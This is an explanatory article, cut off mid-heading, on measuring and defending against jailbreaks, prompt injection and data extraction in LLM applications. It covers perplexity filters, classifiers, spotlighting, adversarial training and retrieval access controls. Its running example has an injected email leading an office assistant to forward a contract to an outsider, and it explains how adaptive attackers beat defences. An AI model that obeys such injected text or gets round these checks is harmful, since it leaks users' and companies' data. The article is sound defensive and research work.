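# How well six defences protect language models against jailbreaks, prompt injection and data extraction

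## The three attacks and how a defence against them is measured

Jailbreaks, prompt injection and data extraction are attacks on software built around a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained or told it to refuse. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of the developer or user. Data extraction means getting a system to reveal memorised training data, its developer's hidden instructions or the documents it can retrieve. Developers defend against all three by cleaning or filtering the text that goes in, adding safety instructions, training the model on attacks, checking what comes out and restricting which documents the system may fetch. Surveys and official guidance often use a table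 to rate each defence high, moderate or low against each attack. Ratings based on tests depend heavily on what the testers counted as a success, how many tries they gave the attacker and how much they let the attacker know.

### How an application handles one request

A company might give its office staff an assistant that can read their email, search the company's files and send messages. Suppose an employee asks it what a supplier has said about a delivery date. The software around the model starts the model's input with the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions and is normally hidden from the user. Here it might tell the model to be brief and not to discuss salaries. The employee's question comes next. The software then searches the mailbox and files for relevant passages and adds them to the input. Engineers call this design, in which the software fetches documents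 at the time of the question to help the model answer, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

The model receives all of this as one text and produces a continuation. The continuation may be an answer for the employee or a tool call, which is a request in a set format for the software to do something, such as open a file or send an email. After a tool call, the software carries out the action, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls software that repeats this loop an "agent". Each round can bring in text from outside the company, since anyone can write to a mailbox, and an action may take effect before any person has looked at it. The six defences act at different points in this process.

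### Who attacks, who suffers and what counts as success

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. For example, an employee might coax an assistant into writing malicious code, which the assistant's developer has forbidden. The harm falls on the people the code is eventually used against, not anyone in the conversation. The attack succeeds only if the answer supplies the forbidden help, so an answer does not count as a success merely for not refusing.

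Prompt injection can also come from the user, who types instructions meant to override the system prompt. In the indirect form, a third party places the instructions in a web page, email, document or tool result. For example, an outsider sends an employee an email containing an instruction. When the employee asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's mail, the assistant follows the instruction and forwards a contract to the outsider. The outsider has never logged in to the assistant, and the victim is the employee, who did nothing unusual. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) likewise distinguish jailbreaks, which set the user against the model's designer, from injections, which set a bad actor against the user. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security company Barracuda had already found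 phishing messages with hidden instructions aimed at AI assistants.

A successful attack on an agent is fairly easy to define. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes the usual test. Testers give the agent a legitimate task, plant a malicious task in data it will encounter along the way, and count a hijack if the agent completes the malicious task.

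Data extraction has three targets, and the victim differs from one to the next:

- **Training data.** A model can reproduce passages it memorised during training, including names, addresses and telephone numbers. The people in those passages are the victims, and they may never have used the system. Success means true reproduction, and testers have to check for it, because a model may also invent such details or, as NIST notes, attach a real one to the wrong person.
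- **The system prompt.** Here the developer loses out, since the prompt may be a trade secret or may describe the system's safeguards. Testers who hold the original can compare it with the answer.
- **Retrieved documents.** A user may get the office assistant to recite a file that it should only have summarised, or one that the user has no right to see. The victim is the company, or the colleague whose file it was.

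The attacker in the last case need not be a user. The forwarded contract was also a retrieved document, and the attacker used an injected email to get it. The three attacks overlap, and *IH-Benchmark* (2026) treats jailbreaks, injections and the theft of system prompts all as cases where a lower-priority instruction overrides a higher-priority one.

### Why the model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data

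SQL injection is a similar problem that older software has largely solved. An attacker types database commands into a field on a web page that should hold only a name or a date, and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's entry separately, so that the database can never execute the entry. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that no such fix is available for language models. A model only uses its input to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the CV contains a hidden sentence telling it to approve the candidate, both the request and the hidden sentence are text that affects the prediction. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning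 a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges can get to act on their behalf.

Developers use special tokens to mark where the system prompt ends, where the user's text begins and which passages came from a tool. OpenAI trains its models to rank these sources in the order system, developer, user, tool. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a dataset for training this ranking, uses the rule that a model should follow an instruction from a lower source only if it is compatible with everything ranked above it. The office assistant should therefore ignore an email that tells it to forward contracts. But the ranking is only learned in training, and nothing in the model enforces it the way an operating system enforces file permissions.

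The habit can fail even when nobody is attacking. *Control Illusion* (2025) gave models pairs of contradictory instructions, such as to answer only in English and only in French, with one in the system prompt and the other in the user's text. This placement did not reliably determine which instruction the models followed. The way a model represents its input may be one reason. According to *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes a different architecture, an ordinary model converts a word into the same string of numbers whether the word belongs to an instruction or to data.

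In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) placed identical passages between different role markers and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from a model's internal activity which markers surrounded a passage. Because the words were the same each time, the probes could learn only from the effect of the markers. They then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening. With the markers in place, the probes gave passages of model reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. With every marker removed, the average was 83%. The style of the text alone was enough to produce almost the whole signal, and where style and marker disagreed, the probes' readings matched the style. The office assistant may therefore give an email that sounds like a request from the employee some of the employee's authority, whatever the email's label.

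### Counting successful attacks

The usual measure of a defence is the attack success rate, which is the share of either attack attempts or attack goals that succeed under a stated test. These two shares can be very different. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that the name is misleading, because most papers report the share of goals reached rather than the share of attacks that worked.

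Suppose testers pick ten goals, each a different thing the office assistant should refuse to do, and make ten attempts at each. Twelve of the hundred attempts succeed: six on one goal, three on another, two on a third and one on a fourth. All attempts at the other six goals fail. Only one of the ten goals is achieved on the first attempt.

| What the testers count | Successes | Attack success rate |
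|---|---|---|
| Every attempt | 12 of 100 | 12% |
| Goals, first attempt only | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Goals, best of ten attempts | 4 of 10 | 40% |

All three rates describe the same experiment, but a reader cannot calculate one from another. Twelve successes on only two of the ten goals would give a best-of-ten rate of 20%, while the same twelve spread across all ten goals would give 100%.

If each attempt independently had the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to show that a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. But real goals differ in difficulty, so the formula overestimates the chance of success. Applied to the 12% above, it would predict 72% for ten attempts, while the table shows 40%. CAISI found a similar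 gap when it tried five malicious tasks on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% over 25. If every task had a 57% chance per attempt, at least one of 25 attempts at each would almost certainly have succeeded, so there must have been some tasks that the agent hardly ever carried out.

Comparing success rates can be meaningless when they are counted by different rules. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published claim that one jailbreak method, with a success rate of 89%, was more effective than another, with 31%. The first method was counted as successful on a goal if any of 392 answers succeeded, while the second had only one answer per goal. With 392 answers, a request with a 1% chance of success per answer would count as a success 98% of the time.

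Someone must also decide whether each answer counts as a successful attack, and with thousands of answers the judge is usually a program. Nguyen and colleagues used two judges to score one family of jailbreaks, which translates requests into less common languages. A check for stock refusal phrases gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a language model that also scored how specific and convincing each answer was gave 2.7%. The researchers read the 50 final answers from one of their three target models and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. Repeated attempts can also widen the gap between judges. When the same 50 requests were sent once to Llama 2, an older open model, without any jailbreak, the success rate was zero under both judges. When each request was sent 100 times, the rate was 100% with the phrase check and 50% with the stricter judge.

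Even a good judge distorts low success rates. If an attack truly succeeds 2% of the time, and the judge recognises every success but mistakes 5% of the failures for successes, the measured rate will be about 7%. A judge's errors can also make two equally weak systems look different. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which attacks truly succeed half the time on both systems and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the judge overcounts successes on one system and undercounts them on the other.

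### Counting harmless requests that a defence blocks

A defence can easily achieve a low attack success rate by blocking too much. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) observes that a defence that blocks every input is perfectly secure but makes the application useless. Testers therefore also need to measure the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs or outputs that a defence blocks.

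Even a low false positive rate can disrupt ordinary use. Suppose the office assistant receives 1,000 emails a day, two of which carry injections, and a filter catches both while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It will block about twelve emails, ten of them harmless. The rate also depends on whether requests or sessions are counted. Pfister and colleagues count sessions, and treat a user's session as spoiled if the defence blocks any request in it. At 1% per request, and assuming independent errors, a session of 20 requests has an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block. They add that a defence inside the model, such as a stricter system prompt, can make answers shorter or worse without blocking anything, which the false positive rate does not measure.

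### What the attacker knows, and whether the attack can change

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access an attacker may have. With full access, also called white-box, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how each change to the input would change the output. At the middle level, the attacker sends inputs and sees the probabilities the model assigned to possible outputs, which show whether a failed attempt came close. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the model's answers. An employee using the office assistant has this lowest level of access, and the outsider who sends an email may see even less, perhaps only whether a forwarded contract arrives. Limited access does not always stop an attack, because attacks prepared on a model whose parameters are public sometimes also work on a closed one, as NIST notes.

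An attacker who sees only the model's answers might still know which filter protects it, either from a published paper or through trial and error. Security engineers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the attacker knows the design. Nasr and colleagues apply this assumption to language models, and also assume that the attacker has a lot of computing power. In their view, a defence that can be broken in a day on rented processors should not count as secure merely because the attack costs money. *AI Insights*, UK government guidance on prompt risks, also advises builders not to rely on keeping details secret, such as where the user's text sits in the prompt.

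The easy way to test a defence is with a fixed attack set, a list of attacks written before the defence and without regard to it. Anyone can repeat the test and compare defences on equal terms. But the attacks on such a list were chosen because they worked against some earlier model, and developers have had time to block them since. An adaptive attacker knows or learns how the defence works and changes the attack to suit, trying something, looking at the response, and revising whatever came closest to working. Both people and programs can do this, but using a program does not by itself make an attack adaptive. Nasr and colleagues criticise evaluations that run a general-purpose search program against a new defence without adjusting the program to that defence. Attackers outside the laboratory do adjust, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*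 gives this as the reason security tests must keep changing.

A defence that stops every attack on a fixed list may be strong, or the list may be outdated, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone. A single verified success by an adaptive attacker proves that the defence can be bypassed. If adaptive attackers fail, that is better evidence for the defence than a perfect score on a fixed list, but it applies only to attackers with no more skill, access or computing time than the testers had.

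## How the six defences work

A developer can defend the office assistant at several stages. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) lists six for a chatbot: training, a guard on the input, changes to the input, intervention while the model is computing, changes to the output, and a guard on the output. An assistant that searches files has a seventh, the choice of documents. The six defences that surveys usually list are kinds of technique, and some work at several stages. For instance, a classifier can screen both an incoming email and the assistant's answer to it.

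*SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies, distinguishes detection, which flags a suspicious text or internal state, from mitigation, which changes something to make an attack less effective. A detector wrongly stops a few harmless requests and leaves the rest unchanged, whereas a mitigation such as rewriting the input alters every request it is applied to, so any loss of quality affects all users.

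### Input sanitisation

The simplest sanitiser compares incoming text with a list of phrases or character sequences from known attacks and rejects anything that matches. Anthropic's guidance for developers recommends this kind of filtering, and suggests that a language model given examples of known jailbreak wording can catch variants that a fixed list would miss. Matching patterns takes almost no time, but it misses attacks whose wording isn't on the list. It also blocks harmless text that quotes an attack, such as a warning email from a company's security team.

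A perplexity filter looks for unnatural text instead of familiar text. Some jailbreaks come from programs that search for a string of tokens that makes the model comply, and the strings they find tend to be gibberish. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *LLM Security*, define it for a text *x* of *t* tokens as

PPL(*x*) = exp( −(1/*t*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | earlier tokens) )

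Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. The formula averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities and then undoes the logarithm. A perplexity of 6 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among six equally likely tokens. Suppose that every word below is one token and that the model assigns these probabilities:

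| Position | "The parcel arrived late" | −log *p* | "Lamp seven herring oblique" | −log *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1.39 | 1/1,000 | 6.91 |
| 2 | 1/10 | 2.30 | 1/20,000 | 9.90 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 1.61 | 1/5,000 | 8.52 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 2.08 | 1/40,000 | 10.60 |
| Average | | 1.84 | | 8.98 |
| Perplexity | | 6.3 | | about 7,950 |

A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would pass the first string and block the second. But averaging can hide a short stretch of gibberish. If the four odd words followed 96 tokens as predictable as those in the first string, the perplexity of the whole text would be only about 8.4. A windowed filter therefore computes perplexity for each short stretch and flags the text if any stretch exceeds the threshold.

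Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) used windows of ten tokens in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity among a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so that ordinary prose would pass. Averaged over five models, the whole-text filter still flagged about 6% of harmless instructions and the windowed filter about 9%. They considered these rates too high to reject every flagged prompt, so they proposed sending flagged prompts to a further defence.

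Misspellings probably cause some such errors. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that the perplexity of "This film is good" under GPT-2, an early language model, rises from 137 to 1,045 when the last word gains an extra "d". The filter can also miss attacks written by people, since Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal note that these usually have perplexities close to those of normal text.

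Paraphrasing uses a second model to rewrite the input, and the main model receives only the new version. The rewrite is meant to preserve the meaning of ordinary requests while making attacks that depend on exact tokens stop working. An attack written as a plain instruction may well still work, since a good paraphrase preserves the instruction. The second model may also refuse to rewrite a harmful request, which adds an unplanned filter. Jain and colleagues found that paraphrasing lowered scores on a test of answer quality by roughly 10 to 15%, partly because the second model sometimes answered the request instead of rewriting it.

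In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's researchers saw no such loss when they paraphrased emails before summarising them. This was a lenient test because a summary discards details anyway, and they warn that prompts with many details might fare worse. They also point out that the main model cannot start until the paraphrase is ready. Users wait for both steps, whereas many filters can run at the same time as the main model.

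Retokenisation changes how the software cuts text into tokens without changing the characters. A common method of tokenising, byte-pair encoding, starts from small units and repeatedly merges pairs that often occur together, so that a frequent word becomes a single token. Jain and colleagues skipped a random share of these merges, so that "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". Models have seen many broken words in training and can usually still read the text, but an attack that needs particular tokens may fail. The text takes up more tokens, so processing it takes more computation, and the quality of answers falls somewhat. One of the models they tested also became more willing to answer plainly worded harmful requests, perhaps because it had learned to refuse them only in their usual tokenisation.

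*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) exploits the fragility of attack strings by altering copies of the prompt and taking a vote on the model's answers. It makes *N* copies and randomly alters *q* per cent of the characters in each. It can insert new characters, replace scattered ones or overwrite one continuous patch. The model answers every copy, and a judge scores each answer 1 for a successful jailbreak and 0 otherwise. The vote counts as "jailbroken" if the average score exceeds a margin γ, normally one half. The program then returns a randomly chosen answer that agrees with the vote.

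Suppose a 200-character prompt ends in a 100-character attack string, with *N* = 5 and *q* = 10. The program alters 20 characters in each copy, on average ten of them in the attack string. It then returns one of the answers from the majority, so the user receives a harmless answer if the attack still works in one copy and a harmful answer if it works in three.

The method assumes that an attack string stops working once some number *k* of its characters have changed, and the guarantee that Robey and colleagues prove depends on this assumption. A jailbreak that relies on a story or a false pretext has no string that is so easily broken. The model must also answer each request *N* times, the answers must be judged, and the random typos make normal answers worse. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) keeps the vote but replaces the typos with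 changes that preserve meaning, to reduce the harm to normal answers.

### Content filtering

A content filter is a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to give a text a score. Program code blocks the text if its score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests, so developers often set it by first deciding how many harmless requests they can accept blocking. For example, in one experiment in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set thresholds so that their classifiers would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots.

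A filter can detect only the kinds of text it has been trained to detect. The email that asks the office assistant to forward a contract contains nothing violent or illegal, so a filter for harmful content finds nothing to flag. Small injection detectors, such as Meta's PromptGuard, instead look for text intended to redirect a model. They use little enough compute to run on every incoming document.

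A filter trained for a different task can raise many false alarms. Google's researchers used ShieldGemma, a model made for moderating harmful content, to look for injections in emails. In tests on 1,000 spam emails without any injection, it wrongly flagged 31% of summaries by one Gemini model and 82% by another. The researchers suggest that spam resembled the material ShieldGemma had learned to flag, and they recommend training a classifier specifically on injections.

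Llama Guard is a guard model, a language model retrained to classify conversations. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, started with a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They trained it on three quarters of a set of about 14,000 labelled prompts and responses and kept the rest for testing. Its input contains a list of forbidden categories with descriptions, an instruction to assess either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the required output format. The first token of its output is "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that token is the score. If the output is "unsafe", a second line lists the violated categories.

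Assessing the user and the assistant separately matters because a safe question can get an unsafe answer. In one example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo, which falls under criminal planning. Inan and colleagues also wanted developers to be able to change the rules without retraining the model. During training, they sometimes deleted the category that a conversation violated and relabelled the conversation "safe", so that the model would learn to apply only the categories it was given.

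*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers trained on data generated from written rules. The rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, describe forbidden content, such as help with acquiring restricted chemicals, and similar but permitted content, such as school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for every category. Other programs then translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains its classifiers on the results, together with a large pool of harmless text to limit wrongful refusals. When a new danger appears, developers edit the rules and generate new data.

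The original system has two classifiers. One checks the user's input, and the other estimates, after every token the model writes, whether the complete answer will be harmful. When the estimate passes the threshold, the software stops the answer, so users do not have to wait for a check on the finished text. In Anthropic's trial, the classifiers raised the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

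A classifier that checks only the answer can miss harmful content if the question has set up a code, because the answer may look innocent on its own. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the question. This increased the compute needed for classification by about half, so they added a first classifier that uses about a third as much compute as the exchange classifier and passes only about 10% of exchanges on to it. On average, the two-stage system uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute per exchange as running the exchange classifier on everything. The first classifier can be oversensitive because wrongly flagging an exchange leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

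Their final version uses even less computing for the first check by using a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model has already produced while working on the exchange. During training, they averaged the probe's scores over consecutive tokens so that one odd token would not cause a whole answer to be flagged. In a trial on live traffic, the combined system flagged 0.05% of exchanges and needed less than a fortieth of the computing of the exchange classifier alone. The system covers only the subjects in its written rules, so a classifier for chemical weapons does not protect the contract.

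### Prompt guidelines

Prompt guidelines are the easiest defence to add. A developer writes in the system prompt what the model must refuse and how. In an example from Anthropic's guidance, a company assistant's prompt lists values such as privacy and includes a fixed sentence for declining requests that conflict with them. The guidelines add a few tokens to each request. They work only if the model gives them more weight than the attacker's text.

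The position of a guideline can matter as much as its wording. Google's researchers added a description of prompt injection to the prompt, with examples of good and bad responses. This guideline had far more effect when placed after the retrieved email than in the system prompt at the start. But the later position also reduced the quality of summaries of harmless emails more, with the average score falling from 0.29 to as low as 0.12.

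Delimiters mark where untrusted text begins and ends. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines et al., 2024) describes a system prompt that identifies the pair of symbols around a document and tells the model not to obey any instructions between them. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal compare this to parameterised queries in databases. The comparison overstates the protection delimiters give, because a language model still reads the symbols, the warning and the document as one text.

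Hines and colleagues also propose datamarking, which inserts a special token throughout the untrusted text to mark the origin of every part. They call these techniques spotlighting. Google's version inserts a control token after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body. This roughly doubles the number of tokens in the email, typically adding 100 to 200.

The experiments in Google's report suggest that the marks worked mostly by breaking up the tokens of the injected text, much as retokenisation does, rather than in the intended way. This made the model less likely to treat the text as an instruction. The researchers therefore expect the method to do poorly in languages such as Chinese and Japanese, where a single character can carry the meaning of a word. If they are right, this guideline is partly a form of input sanitisation, and its strength may depend on the script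 as much as on how well the model follows it.

Another technique, called a sandwich in surveys, repeats the user's task after the untrusted text, so that trusted instructions stand on both sides of it. After the supplier's email, the office assistant's prompt might repeat that the employee only wants to know the delivery date. This relies on the influence of late instructions and adds only one sentence to the prompt. Google's "Warning" defence puts a prohibition in the same place, telling the model not to reveal the user's private information. That suits an assistant that should never share such data, but some users will want their assistant to send their passport number to a travel agent.

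A search program can also write the guideline. It tries many versions of a safety prompt against a collection of attacks and keeps the changes that make refusals more likely, while checking that normal answers remain useful. Luo and Han list two such methods, RPO and DPP. Other methods optimise the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which requires access to the model's internals. The search takes a lot of computation, but using the resulting prompt takes little. Hong and colleagues caution that safety prompts are highly sensitive to exact wording, so a prompt tuned on one model and one set of attacks may not suit another.

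### Response monitoring

Some attacks are easier to recognise by the output they produce. In exact matching, a short program searches each answer for secret text before the user sees it. For the office assistant, that text could be a confidential project name in the system prompt. To protect the whole prompt, the program can look for any run of, say, eight consecutive words from it. This method is fast and almost never blocks a harmless answer if the secret is distinctive, but it misses secrets that have been translated, summarised or put through a simple encoding. It also requires a list of secrets, which developers have for a system prompt but rarely for everything that a model memorised in training.

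A second model can judge cases that exact matching misses. Google's researchers tested self-reflection, in which the main model receives a description of prompt injection, about 200 tokens long, and decides whether the retrieved text or its own draft answer contains one. This requires an extra call to the model. The check can run while the main model is writing if it covers only the retrieved text, but the user has to wait if it also covers the answer. The verdicts varied greatly with the wording of the description.

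Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal describe a less direct check called backtranslation. A model reads the main model's answer and guesses what question could have led to it. The software then gives the guessed question to the main model and rejects the original request if the main model refuses. If the original request disguised a harmful question, the guess has a good chance of stating it plainly. This adds two steps after the first answer.

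For agents, it is often most useful to check the action. Google's user instruction classifier receives the employee's request and the tool call that the model proposes, but not the retrieved email. If the employee asked for a summary and the model proposes sending a message, the classifier can block the call because the action doesn't match the request. To get text to this classifier, an attacker would also have to manipulate the main model into including it in the tool call.

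The check relies on the attacker wanting something visibly different from what the user wants. Google's report describes a case where that isn't true, in which a user asks the assistant to forward work emails to a work account and an injection changes the recipient. The check can miss this because the user did ask to forward emails. It could also block steps that a legitimate task needs but that look unrelated to the request. The researchers did not measure how often their classifier would do this.

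Logs and alerts help after an attack has happened. The software records requests, retrieved documents, tool calls and blocked answers, and notifies a person when something unusual happens, such as dozens of refused requests from one account. Anthropic advises developers to analyse outputs regularly and use what they find to improve prompts and filters. *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey by Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), describes traceback methods for retrieval systems, which estimate which documents led to a bad answer so that someone can remove them. Logging adds hardly any delay and blocks no requests, but it does not prevent the first successful attack. The logs also contain private text that needs protection.

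### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the model's parameters, so it acts before any request arrives. Researchers usually write its aim as a min-max objective:

min over θ of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over *a* in *A* of *L*(θ; *a*(*x*), *y*) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, *x* is an input and *y* is the response that developers want. *A* is the set of attacks considered, and *a*(*x*) is the input after an attack has altered it. The loss *L* is large when the model's response is far from *y*. The inner part searches for the attack that causes the current model's largest loss. The outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss, averaged over many inputs.

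The search for attacks and the training against them have to alternate, because fixing one weakness may create another. Suppose two attacks on the same request cause losses of 3.0 and 0.4. Training against the first attack lowers its loss to 0.9, but the change in parameters raises the loss from the second to 1.5. The second attack now causes the higher loss, and a new search would find it.

Searching for new attacks during training is practical for image classifiers, where fewer than ten small calculation steps can produce a strong attack. Jain and colleagues point out that finding a single attack string for a language model can take hours on several processors. Developers therefore often collect attacks once and reuse them in training. This takes much less computation, but the model may learn to resist the collected attacks and remain vulnerable to others.

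Jain and colleagues mixed harmful requests written by people into ordinary training data and trained the model to refuse them. In some runs, these requests made up a fifth of the examples. When they also trained the model to avoid the harmful answers, it began to repeat the same words in response to almost every instruction. Lowering the share of harmful requests did not help. Resistance to attacks and ordinary usefulness depend on the same parameters, so poorly designed training can ruin both.

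For Gemini 2.5, Google's researchers generated their stored attacks automatically. They wrote varied conversations in which an assistant uses tools, ran several attack programs against the model, and kept the injections that worked. To get good responses to the same inputs, they added the "Warning" text to the prompt and kept the answers in which the model carried out the user's task and ignored the injection. They then trained the model to give those answers, so that it would behave as if the warning were always there. They combined this training with reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour and needs no example answers.

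Several other methods change what the model learns from each example:

- **StruQ** separates the developer's instruction from the data with reserved markers, and ordinary code removes any copies of these markers from the data. Its creators then train the model on examples with instructions hidden in the data, where the correct response follows only the real instruction.
- **SecAlign** gives the model two responses to each such example, one that follows the real instruction and one that follows the injected one. Training raises the probability of the first relative to the second, so the model learns what to avoid as well as what to do.
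- **Circuit Breakers** works on the model's internal activity. Training pushes the activity that accompanies harmful answers away from its original pattern, so that the model can no longer continue them coherently, and keeps the activity for harmless answers close to what it was. The method needs examples of harmful answers more than examples of attacks, so it stretches the definition of adversarial training.
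- **Instruction-hierarchy training** teaches a ranking of sources such as OpenAI's. Besides conflicts between sources, the examples include compatible requests from lower sources, so that the model does not learn to reject everything that comes from them.

All these methods rely on the model generalising from the training examples to attacks it was not trained on. They add little or no delay to a request because the training is done beforehand. However, the training must be repeated for every new model, and it may make the model refuse harmless requests that resemble attacks. Only someone who can change the model's parameters can use these methods. The company with the office assistant usually rents its model, so it has to rely on whatever resistance the developer provides.

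### Retrieval safeguards

To find documents, a typical system converts the question and each stored passage into a vector, or list of numbers. It compares the question's vector with each passage's and gives the model the *k* most similar passages. Tran and colleagues write this as selecting the top *k* values of σ(*E*(*q*), *E*(*D*ᵢ)), where *E* produces the vectors and σ measures the similarity between the question *q* and the passage *D*ᵢ. The formula has no term for who is asking or who wrote the passage.

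Before searching, the software uses the employee's access rights to exclude every document that the employee could not open directly. If the employee can't open a salary file, it never enters the model's input, so no prompt can extract it from there. The software has to apply the employee's rights rather than its own, because the assistant's search service can usually read everything. Tran and colleagues mention a demonstration in which Microsoft's Copilot exposed content from a confidential document that was supposedly gone. Deletions and changes to access rights therefore have to reach the search index as well as the original files.

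Access rights add almost no delay and refuse only what company policy already forbids. But they don't stop an attack through an email with injected instructions. The employee may read that email and the contract the attacker wants, so the assistant can retrieve both without breaking a rule.

Source vetting screens passages by where they came from. A developer can admit only certain collections, require approval for new documents, or rank passages from established sources higher. Some systems also clean the documents first, for example by removing text that a web page hides from human readers. Vetting depends on trusted sources staying trustworthy. It can also exclude useful material, and an assistant that reads email has to accept text from strangers.

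Combining vector search with keyword search makes it harder for one planted passage to reach the top. Vector search finds passages with a similar meaning to the question, while keyword search favours passages that share words with it, especially rare words. A common method gives each passage 1/(60 + rank) points from each search. A planted passage that ranks first for vectors but fortieth for keywords scores 1/61 + 1/100 = 0.026. A genuine passage that ranks third for vectors and second for keywords scores 1/63 + 1/62 = 0.032, so it ranks higher overall. The benefit disappears if the planted passage does well in both searches.

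A similarity threshold makes the system return only passages that reach a minimum score. Without it, the basic formula always returns *k* passages, even when none are relevant, so an aimless question can still bring private text into the model's input. The threshold does not stop a passage written to match the question closely, and a strict setting will leave some legitimate questions unanswered.

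The software can also check passages against one another. Tran and colleagues describe filters that discard a passage if it conflicts with the rest, and GRADA, a method that links similar passages in a graph and ranks suspicious ones lower. These methods depend on most retrieved passages being genuine, so they may discard the truth when only one document contains it.

Rewriting passages limits how much of a document can reach the user word for word. A model summarises each passage or removes personal details, and the main model works only from the result. This may also disrupt an injected instruction, for the same reasons as paraphrasing. Rewriting needs another model call for each passage. It may also remove exact figures and wording, which is a serious loss if the employee is asking about a clause in a contract.

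With RobustRAG, the model answers the question from each passage separately, and the software combines the answers in a way that limits the influence of any single one. Suppose the employee asks for the delivery date and the system finds five passages. The model answers Thursday from four of them and Friday from a planted one, so the combined answer is Thursday. If all five passages had been in one input, the planted one could have included an instruction to ignore the others. Under certain conditions, this separation supports a mathematical guarantee. The method needs one model call per passage, and it suits questions with short answers better than questions that require facts from several documents.

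### Checks by a model and checks by program code

Most of these defences combine a language model or classifier with ordinary program code. The split between them does not follow the six categories:

| Defence | What a model does | What program code does |
|---|---|---|
| Input sanitisation | Computes token probabilities, paraphrases, answers and judges altered copies | Matches patterns, applies thresholds, alters characters, counts votes |
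| Content filtering | Scores the text | Applies the threshold and stops the text |
| Prompt guidelines | Follows the guideline, or fails to | Inserts the guideline and the marks |
| Response monitoring | Judges answers and tool calls | Matches secrets, restricts tools and recipients, keeps logs |
| Adversarial training | Resists the attack | Nothing once training is over, except in methods such as StruQ |
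| Retrieval safeguards | Produces vectors, rewrites passages, answers from each passage | Enforces access rights and source lists, applies thresholds, combines results |

A model can recognise a harmful request in words that no programmer anticipated. But any text it reads from the attacker can influence its verdict, just as it can influence the main model. Google's report acknowledges this weakness in the classifier that reads retrieved emails. The user instruction classifier doesn't see the email, which reduces the attacker's influence but doesn't remove it. Many defences that rely on a model's judgement have since failed against attackers who adapted to them.

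Program code gives the same result on the same input every time, and no sentence in an email can change an employee's access rights. But programmers must be able to state the rule exactly, which they cannot do for "send only what the employee would want to send". They can for "send email only to addresses inside the company", and that rule would keep the assistant from emailing the stolen contract to an outsider however the injection was worded. Exact rules must also be broad enough for ordinary work, and an assistant that may email only colleagues cannot answer the supplier.

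Even when code enforces them, rules about wording are weaker than rules about access or actions, because an attacker can rephrase a blocked sentence. A search that excludes the salary file does so however the request is worded. Code can also contain mistakes. While Sharma and colleagues were testing their classifiers, a bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer as harmful.

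## How surveys build the table and assign ratings

Anyone who builds a table of defences and attacks has to choose the rows and columns, decide what an entry means, gather evidence and turn it into ratings such as "high" and "moderate". Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal did all of this in their May 2025 survey, and they explain their ratings in the text. Their table sets 16 defences against 10 attacks. A tick marks each attack that a defence addresses, and the final column gives a rating of the defence's effectiveness.

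### Choosing the columns

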